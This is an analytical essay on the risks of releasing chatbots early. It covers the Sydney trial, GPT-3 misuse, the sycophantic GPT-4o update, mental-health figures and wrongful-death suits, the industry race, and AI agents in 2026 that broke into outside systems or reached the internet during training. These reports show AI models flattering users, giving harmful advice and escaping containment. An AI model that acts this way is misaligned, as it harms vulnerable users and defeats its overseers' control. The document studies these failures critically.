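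Microsoft told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing more than a year before. The tests in India may therefore have used a different model from the one in Bing, and Microsoft may have believed the new model had fixed the problem. But a small trial had produced a written description of the fault eleven weeks before the launch. Microsoft could therefore have discovered without millions of users that its chatbot could turn hostile, and it needed to check whether the new version still did.

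### What GPT-3's customers taught OpenAI

Defenders of early release have better evidence in what OpenAI learned from GPT-3. Before the model had customers, OpenAI worried most about political propaganda, and about malicious code from a related model. But OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some used it to advertise dubious medical products, and others to act out racist fantasies.

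Real use also led OpenAI to reconsider one of its safeguards. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so the company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. In a pilot study of longer outputs, it found that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It came to think that short posts that make a misleading story look popular might be the greater danger.

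OpenAI would not have learned this from academic tests. It found that many of them did not resemble the misuse it was seeing, partly because some used multiple-choice questions to judge a program that people use to write. It built new tests and filters from what it had learned, and used the filters to clean the training data for later models.

However, OpenAI learned this without a free website. It said that starting with a small number of users was a way to learn "at small scale" before a larger launch.

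### The flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI had a large testing operation and hundreds of millions of users, but it still released a bad update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was markedly more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT wrote several that praised hunger.

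The fault came partly from a reward OpenAI had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

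Before the launch, OpenAI had put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Safety tests, mostly of help for malicious users | No reason to stop the launch |
| A trial in which a small share of users got the new version | Those users seemed to like it |
| Expert staff talking to the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |

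OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the experts' unease, and later said this was "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

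Supporters of iterative deployment can point out that the public found in a weekend what the tests had missed, and that a company can replace a hosted model within days. OpenAI similarly wrote that real use helps it notice subtle changes in tone.

But the public found a kind of fault that researchers already knew about. OpenAI had named sycophancy in a footnote to GPT-4's system card two years earlier, and noted that it can get worse as models grow. Anthropic's researchers had measured it in 2022. In 2025 OpenAI had staff studying related behaviour, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy. A few dozen prepared conversations in which the user was plainly wrong might have revealed the change.

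The trial with real users had meanwhile given a misleading result. More users would have made the result more precise but no more useful, because users rated how much they liked each reply, and many liked being flattered. After the episode OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings were good, and to consider an extra trial with volunteers who would comment directly.

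### Users in crisis

OpenAI said the episode had also made it recognise how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Some users belonged to more than one group.

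Altman had claimed 800 million weekly users that month. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* uses that figure to calculate that the first group contained about 560,000 people. On the same assumption, the second contained about 1.2 million. OpenAI was counting people whose messages suggested a mental health emergency, whatever their reason for using ChatGPT, although the article describes the 560,000 as turning to it for mental health help.

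These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because they include some who would have been in crisis anyway and perhaps some who got useful advice, such as a helpline number. OpenAI also warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect, and that a system sensitive enough to find them will mistakenly flag some healthy people.

OpenAI used the same data to improve the product. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped write better replies and judge the results. In difficult conversations, clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o to users with severe symptoms such as psychosis or mania, and 52 per cent fewer on suicide and self-harm. The clinicians' agreement on what counted as a good reply ranged from 71 to 77 per cent.

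OpenAI's automated tests showed a larger change. On hard conversations about mental health, the updated GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the version released in August. OpenAI said in an addendum to GPT-5's system card that it had built the new mental health tests around cases where its existing models were falling short. A test made from an old model's failures will give that model a low score, so the comparison probably exaggerates the overall improvement. OpenAI separately estimated that unsatisfactory replies on mental health in everyday use had fallen by 65 per cent.

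OpenAI did not add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models until almost three years after ChatGPT's launch. Mass use had probably shown the company how often these problems came up in conversations. But fewer than 200 clinicians defined what counted as a good reply, and OpenAI could have recruited such a group before any launch.

### Lawsuits over deaths

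Families allege that ChatGPT contributed to their relatives' deaths. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that the chatbot encouraged him and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and has attributed any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The article also describes four wrongful death suits from November 2025, and another over a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself.

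Other plaintiffs blame the chatbot for attacks on strangers. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT enabled the gunman. Law360 reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over that shooting, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Field (2026) reports in *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* that survivors of a February 2026 attack filed 30 more suits that September.

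The cases multiplied in the autumn of 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October. The states coordinated their suits and used the same lawyers, so their complaints share long identical passages and do not reflect eight independent investigations. The states accuse OpenAI of hurting children and misleading the public about its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. On 16 October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

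All these claims are still allegations. Courts will have to judge whether the chatbot caused a death or was one influence among many, and whether OpenAI could have foreseen the death. Lawsuits also don't show how common such harm is, because lawyers choose the strongest cases and most users in distress never sue.

One lawsuit complicates the claim that developers can quickly correct a released model. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medicine. She reportedly died on 12 February 2026, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app the next day. The company called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it had since discontinued. It had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK published *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

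OpenAI reversed the sycophantic update within days but kept the underlying model, GPT-4o, in ChatGPT for more than nine months afterwards. It tried to retire GPT-4o when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying users within days because many of them protested. This resembles the problem Collingridge described. A company can easily undo a change that users have had for a few days, but by August some users had become attached to GPT-4o, and clinicians were worried about that attachment, among other things.

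### Was ChatGPT released too early?

Some psychiatrists think these harms show that OpenAI released ChatGPT too early. Allen Frances, an emeritus professor of psychiatry at Duke University, and a computer scientist argue in *A Not So Happy Third Birthday for ChatGPT* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022 without enough stress and field testing. They say that chatbots validate suicidal and psychotic thoughts because companies want to keep people looking at the screen, and that psychiatrists must now always consider whether a chatbot has caused or worsened a patient's symptoms.

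Their article is an opinion piece and gives no count of such patients. They also describe ChatGPT as a skilful, empathic therapist for people with mild symptoms and a companion for lonely people. A full account would have to include the people it helped, who have no reason to sue.

The criticism fits later decisions better than the original launch. Several of the best-known cases involve GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward that made it more flattering a year later. Field tests of the 2022 chatbot could not have revealed faults that OpenAI introduced in 2025. But they might have shown how easily people confide in a machine, which would have given the company an earlier reason to test each new version with clinicians.

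Frances and his co-author have a stronger point when they call users "unwilling and unwitting guinea pigs". OpenAI labelled ChatGPT a research preview, but a teenager using it for help with homework had agreed only to a website's terms of use. People in a medical trial have to give informed consent, and researchers can stop the trial if participants come to harm.

### Harm before release

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no public users. Laboratories' own AI agents reached outside systems during testing or training, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. Eight US states suing OpenAI included "cyberhacking agents" in their complaints, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. OpenAI said it was still reviewing its misaligned models but had found nothing else close to the July incident.

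More public use would probably not have revealed the danger. Someone who asks ChatGPT to improve a letter doesn't give it hacking tools, a lot of computing power or hours to work unsupervised. The public versions also have safeguards, which developers often switch off when they test how much harm a model can do.

These incidents complicate the argument for keeping models in the laboratory longer. Extra months of testing make the public safer only if the model stays contained during the tests. If it can reach the internet, each further test gives it another chance to cause harm, and the people harmed have even less say than ChatGPT's users.

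Developers had been checking for a related danger since 2022. Before GPT-4's release, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The centre concluded that it probably could not yet do so. A small group of specialists was the right choice for that question, and still would be, but by 2026 the models were capable enough that testing them could be dangerous. Testers now need reliable isolation and someone watching while the agents work, and having more users does not provide either.

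### How many users it takes

Simple probability gives a first idea of how large a trial needs to be. Suppose a fault affects a share *p* of users during the trial. If *n* people take part and run into it independently of one another, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of users affected | Chance that 300 testers see it | Testers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
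| 1 in 10 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal planning | 36% | About 2,000 |
| 0.07%, its estimate for signs of psychosis or mania | 19% | About 4,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | About 3 million |

A few hundred people are enough to find faults that appear often, such as invented facts or constant flattery, if they are told to look. They can also find many rare dangers, because experts can test for them from the start, as when a chemist asks the model how to make a poison, rather than waiting for them to turn up by chance.

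Misuse is harder to anticipate because testers have to guess what other people will want. But OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 suggests that a trial with thousands of varied users can find much of it.

Conversations with people in crisis are in the same range. At OpenAI's 2025 rates, a trial with 10,000 ordinary users would include about fifteen people a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Clinicians could study those conversations, with consent, and offer help. But the trial would have to last long enough for people to form habits. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it was seeing much more use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had a year earlier. A six-month trial in 2022 might well have missed this use, however many people took part.

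It takes millions of users to find very rare faults, or to see effects that arise only because so many people rely on the same system. GPT-4's system card gives the example of several banks consulting the model about risks to the economy. If they all get similar answers, they may make the same mistake at once, and 300 testers cannot reproduce that effect.

Researchers cannot tell from users alone, even millions of them, whether a chatbot makes people ill. They would have to compare users with similar people who don't use one, and such people become harder to find as the number of users grows.

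## Whether public release started or sped up the race

Companies were competing over language models well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the release did not start the race. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all had large models by then, and Anthropic was worried enough about an arms race to hold Claude back. ChatGPT's release could still have led companies to sell chatbots sooner, test them less, or reach dangerous capabilities earlier. The evidence is much better for the first two effects than for the third.

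### What rivals did after the launch

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had redirected several teams to respond. In January the newspaper reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned to help review its plans. Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products that year and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI.

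| Date | What happened | What already existed before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announced a larger investment in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion | A partnership since 2019, and talks about new money by October 2022 |
| 6 February | Google announced Bard | LaMDA, the model behind it |
| 7 February | Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot | A chatbot called Sydney, on trial in India |
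| 24 February | Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers | Earlier Meta models that researchers could download |
| 14 March | Anthropic released Claude, on the same day as GPT-4 | A working Claude, by Anthropic's account |
| 21 March | Google began admitting the public to Bard | Small public trials of LaMDA |
| 20 April | Google announced the merger of its two main AI laboratories | Two separate laboratories |

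Most of these products had been in preparation for months or years, so ChatGPT cannot explain why they existed, though it helps explain why so many came out within a few weeks of each other. Microsoft also wanted a contest with Google. On the day of the Bing launch, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *The Verge* that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The next day Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after journalists found a factual error in an advertisement for Bard.

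Google also seems to have lowered its standards. It had withheld a model similar to Bard from the public for more than a year over safety concerns. But in April 2023 Bloomberg reported that employees who tried Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk evaluation that found it unready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority. The employees may have been unusually critical, but their account fits the earlier report that the company would accept more risk.

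### Faster products and faster research

If a company has already built a model, it can release it early as a chatbot without bringing dangerous AI closer. To show that ChatGPT sped up research, critics need evidence that developers built stronger models sooner than they otherwise would have.

Google intended to develop AI faster. When Sundar Pichai announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge, he wrote that the new team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". New competitors also arrived. Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause, and that July he announced his own laboratory, xAI.

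It is harder to tell whether ChatGPT's release sped up AI development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the most advanced models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The rate was about the same before and after ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic also took until early 2024 to release models that could compete with GPT-4, about a year after its launch and a year and a half after OpenAI finished training it.

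But a steady trend can hide a large effect of public release, because continuing the trend takes more money each year. Suppose the computing used in the largest training run quadruples every year, while the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. Better chips then provide a factor of about 1.4 a year, and spending has to grow by a factor of about 2.8. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2022 would be followed three years later by one that cost about $2.3 billion. Few companies would have spent that much before anyone had shown that the public wanted the product. On this view, ChatGPT sped up research by attracting the money to continue a trend that would otherwise have flattened.

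The companies' accounts are consistent with that, though capital spending rose only after a delay. Alphabet's, which covers data centres and much else, was about $31 billion in 2022 and $32 billion in 2023, then rose to about $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Meta's fell in 2023 before more than doubling over the next two years. Sales of AI chips rose sooner. Nvidia, which makes most of them, sold about $15 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2023, $47.5 billion the following year and $115 billion the year after that.

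Not all of this spending was a response to ChatGPT. GPT-4 was a much better model, and investors might have been excited by it anyway. But GPT-4 had no customers of its own until March 2023, after the rush to invest had begun.

Competition also slowed research in one respect, by making companies more secretive. The *Washington Post* reported that in February 2023 Jeff Dean told Google's researchers to publish their work only after the company had turned it into products. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size and training methods, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to copy a method, but it also keeps the same information from outside safety researchers.

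### What OpenAI's forecasters advised

In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI defined "acceleration risk" as the risk that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety work before releasing the model.

OpenAI then tried to estimate the effect of the launch itself. It asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how changes to the launch's timing, its publicity and the way OpenAI sold the model would affect measurable signs of acceleration. The changes they predicted would reduce acceleration included waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

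OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 rather than waiting a further six months, until September. It also publicised the launch. Its president demonstrated the model in a live broadcast, the company advertised the model's scores on professional exams, and several businesses announced products built on it the same day. OpenAI did at first restrict access to paying subscribers and developers on a waiting list, but the system card does not connect that choice with the forecasts.

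OpenAI gave a reason to doubt the advice about publicity. It wrote that it had learned from recent launches that quiet publicity may do little when a model offers "novel accessible capabilities". It did not name ChatGPT, but the description fits, since ChatGPT had spread within days of a modest blog post. If access provokes rivals more than advertising does, a developer that wants to avoid a race has to restrict access or wait. The forecasters had also recommended waiting.

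The report does not give the size of either effect, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters thought a six-month delay would slow the field by a week or by half a year. OpenAI called the method experimental. It did not explain why it rejected the delay, beyond a general statement that the launch balanced reducing risk against useful applications and learning from use. A company could reasonably decide that a small reduction in acceleration was not worth six months without the product, but OpenAI published the advice without the figures needed to judge whether it had weighed that tradeoff well.

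OpenAI separately studied GPT-4's effect on other countries and concluded that the model would most likely affect them by increasing demand there for competitors' products. It listed government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, and knowledge that scientists pass on in person among the factors that could intensify AI acceleration. Baidu presented its Ernie chatbot in Beijing two days after GPT-4's launch, but it had announced that plan in February, so this too looks more like a response to ChatGPT.

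The system card also quotes a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Because the promise applies only at the end of a race, it did not restrain the competition over chatbots in 2023, when no company claimed to be that close.

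### Whether someone else would have gone first

People who think the launch did little harm point out that other companies were also developing and releasing language models. Meta had opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to Americans in August 2022. Two weeks before ChatGPT, it had also released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, but it withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model invented facts. Character.AI was already open to the public. Hassabis told *TIME* in January 2023 that DeepMind was considering a private trial of its chatbot Sparrow that year. Anthropic had finished a version of Claude but had not released it.

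Microsoft's Bing is the best evidence that ChatGPT sped up the race by months at most. Microsoft had been testing a chatbot in India before ChatGPT came out, and it launched the public version 69 days after ChatGPT's release. Even if Microsoft hurried the last stage, it would probably have had something to release during 2023 anyway.

Bing does little to excuse OpenAI, however, because OpenAI supplied the model. The public would have had Bing soon afterwards even if OpenAI had not put a chat window on GPT-3.5 in November. But if OpenAI had kept its models from the public by every route, Bing would not have appeared in that form either, and the next candidates to release a chatbot were Google, Meta and Anthropic.

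These companies had language models, but that is weaker evidence that they planned to release them than is often assumed. Google had LaMDA for eighteen months before ChatGPT but gave the public only narrow demonstrations, and Anthropic says it was waiting for another company to release first. Meta released its chatbots, but none became popular enough to alarm Google. A race required a product that a rival's executives could not ignore, and in late 2022 only OpenAI was clearly about to release one.

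So holding ChatGPT back could have delayed the race by a few months if Bing or a better Meta chatbot had become a hit, or by a year or more if every cautious company had kept waiting. Amodei estimated that Anthropic gained the world "a few months" by waiting, but that was while OpenAI was free to launch.

The shorter estimate makes it hard for OpenAI's defenders to claim both that the launch of ChatGPT made little difference to the race and that it gave society years of warning. Altman's case for early release compares it with five more years of private work. If rivals were about to launch anyway, those five years of private work would not have happened, and ChatGPT gave the public only a few extra months to prepare.

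### The overhang argument

OpenAI's 2023 plan included another reason not to wait. If developers hold back while chips keep improving, unused computing power builds up, which researchers call an overhang. Whoever resumes work can then jump to a much stronger model in one step, leaving society less time to adjust to it.

The longer the delay, the larger the jump. If the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years, developers could buy about 19 per cent more for the same money after a six-month halt, and 5.7 times as much after a five-year halt. When the computing used in training runs is quadrupling every year, the five-year jump equals only about fifteen months of ordinary growth. Better training methods would add to the jump if researchers kept inventing them during the halt.

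Critics doubt that the stock of unused chips would be so large. Companies build chip factories and data centres because they expect customers, and ChatGPT brought those customers, so without ChatGPT there would have been less hardware to leave idle. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked in 2023 for other technologies that had paused and then leapt back to their earlier trend, and found no convincing example. Critics also point out that Altman was reported in February 2024 to be seeking trillions of dollars for new chip factories, which a developer who feared a surplus of computing power would have little reason to build.

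Applying the argument to ChatGPT is also confused, because holding back a release does not stop training. Had OpenAI kept its chatbot private and gone on building GPT-5, its chips would have been in use and no hardware overhang would have built up. The public would still have been shocked, because its first chatbot would have been stronger, but a developer could reduce that shock by describing its progress or giving selected users access. A hardware overhang appears only if withholding the product also leaves research short of money. In that case, the delay would postpone dangerous models too, and the later jump in capability must be weighed against the time gained.

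### Anthropic after it joined the race

Anthropic's later history is evidence of how long a cautious company stays cautious once it has rivals to keep up with. In its March 2023 essay on safety, Anthropic said it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That suggests a policy of following the frontier without pushing it. Yet in April 2023 *TechCrunch* reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than any then available, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch.

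On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat its competitors, including GPT-4, on most common tests. Some people in AI safety accused the company of breaking a promise. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, recalled Amodei telling him that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Others replied that Anthropic had never published such a commitment, and that a small lead over a year-old model did little to advance the frontier. Both accounts may be accurate, since a private assurance can influence what investors and recruits believe without binding the company. Outsiders therefore have good reason to give such assurances little weight.

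Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made that commitment conditional. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change makes sense in a race, because if one company stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous model a few weeks later from a less careful company. But if every company pledges to stop only when it is comfortably ahead, none has to stop when competition is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

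In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since acknowledged that a company can pull others towards better safety practices more forcefully when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". As an example of this pull, he describes recruits telling the companies they turned down that they had chosen Anthropic for some responsible practice, which makes those companies more interested in adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that this happens but thinks Anthropic's racing also induces others to race. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, the method still works to some extent for a company in second place. If so, Anthropic could have had part of the benefit without leading.

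### The pauses of 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests, so the harm that critics had predicted from a race was no longer hypothetical. OpenAI and Anthropic then slowed some of their work. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He blamed commercial incentives for making the risks worse.

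| When | Company | What it stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026, for two weeks | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs and tests |
| August, for several weeks | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and some riskier training | New product releases |
| Late September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal tool use for its most capable models | Its public services |
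| October | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on GPT-6.2 |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Initial training of its next frontier model | Smaller research projects and updates to existing models |

OpenAI has confirmed its pauses in its own posts. On 18 August it wrote that it had stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, and that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to research. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training runs were still on hold that day. OpenAI later said it had restarted the largest of these runs on 28 August. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

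The September pause began after a model in training exploited a misconfiguration and reached the internet. Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates this to 2 September. Other reports of OpenAI's account say the 20th, which fits an announcement late in the month. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, so if the later date is right, the pause lasted at most eleven days. During the pause, OpenAI looked for other ways a model could reach the internet. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the company's own AI agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. OpenAI now cuts off internet access while it trains its most capable models.

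Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also delayed OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, the month after it had planned to release the earlier version. By then, employees at both companies were discussing whether some models should ever be released.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if safety work fell short. He considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems. Scripps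 News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

To limit the race inside the company, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build a stronger one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

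These decisions are evidence against the bleakest view of the race, in which competition prevents any company from slowing down. OpenAI slowed down while it was losing ground. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that OpenAI's revenue had risen from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it trailed Anthropic.

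But the companies had other reasons to stop. OpenAI's models had broken into others' systems, which exposed the company to lawsuits and regulators. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to stop thieves from copying its models, which protects its shareholders as well as the public. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its stock market listing documents, then presented the delay as safety leadership five weeks later. The post argues that Anthropic did move the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule.

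A company's restraint can influence only rivals that know about it. Rivals now know about it but cannot check it, and a rival that doubts a pause has little reason to match it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Outside evaluators with access to the companies' internal work could provide some of that, and Anthropic has begun to give them that access.

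Others think the pauses are far too short to matter. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower work. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. His company's six-week delay is consistent with that view only because its other research continued. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he acknowledged that smaller projects would make up some of the lost time.

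### A simple model of preparation time

The arguments about notice and about the race can go into one calculation. The figures here are an illustration, not an estimate. As before, *S* is the date when the public would take the technology seriously without an early release, and *D* is the date when it would become dangerous, but both are now in months. Safety work, by companies and everyone else, proceeds at a rate *r*₀ before the public takes notice and at *r*₁ afterwards. The total done before the danger arrives is

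*r*₀*S* + *r*₁(*D* − *S*)

An early release brings public notice forward by *a* months and the danger forward by *d* months. (The earlier formula used *b* for *d*.) The total becomes

*r*₀(*S* − *a*) + *r*₁(*D* − *d* − *S* + *a*)

Subtracting the first total from the second gives *a*(*r*₁ − *r*₀) − *r*₁*d*, so release yields more safety work only if

*d* < *a*(1 − *r*₀/*r*₁)

Suppose release makes society take notice 24 months earlier, and work on the danger goes a quarter as fast before notice as after it. Release then lets society get more done before the danger arrives, provided it brings the danger forward by less than 24 × ¾, or 18 months. Bringing it forward by a year would meet that condition, but with two years, society would have done more without release, by working at the slower pace for longer.

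| Assumption | *a*, in months | *r*₀/*r*₁ | Release gains if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's five years in private | 60 | ¼ | 45 months |
| The example above | 24 | ¼ | 18 months |
| Quiet work is half as productive | 24 | ½ | 12 months |
| Quiet work is just as productive | 24 | 1 | Never gains |
| A rival would have launched three months later | 3 | ¼ | About 2 months |

The simpler rule used earlier was that release helps whenever it brings public attention forward by more than it brings danger forward. That rule assumes nobody does any safety work before the public takes notice, which was never true. Anthropic published useful research while Claude was private, and OpenAI spent months testing GPT-4.

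The case for early release is stronger if *a* is large and *r*₀/*r*₁ is small. Its defenders can point out that governments had no AI safety institutes until a year after ChatGPT. Advocates of keeping models private think the ratio is much closer to one, at least for the technical research they care about most, because specialists already knew the problem was serious. They can add that competition may lower *r*₁. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The two groups could agree about ChatGPT's effects and still reach opposite answers because they are counting different kinds of work.

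The value of *d* is the least certain. It could be a few weeks or months if investors would have funded ever larger models without a popular chatbot, or years if they funded the growth in computing because of ChatGPT's success. Later restraint can recover some of the time, but a six-week delay at one company recovers at most six weeks, and less if its rivals keep going.

The last row of the table assumes that ChatGPT made little difference to when the public got a chatbot. In that case, the possible gain almost disappears, and so does most of the possible harm, because a launch three months later would probably have started much the same race three months later.

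The model also counts every month of safety work as equally useful. Researchers may learn more from working on stronger models, a point in the race argument Scott Alexander put forward on OpenAI's behalf, and some problems may need years of thought no matter how many people work on them. The model leaves out the people a chatbot helps or harms before the dangerous date. It also holds the severity of the danger constant whenever that date comes, although companies that have spent years racing may reach it with weaker safeguards and less trust in one another than companies that took longer.
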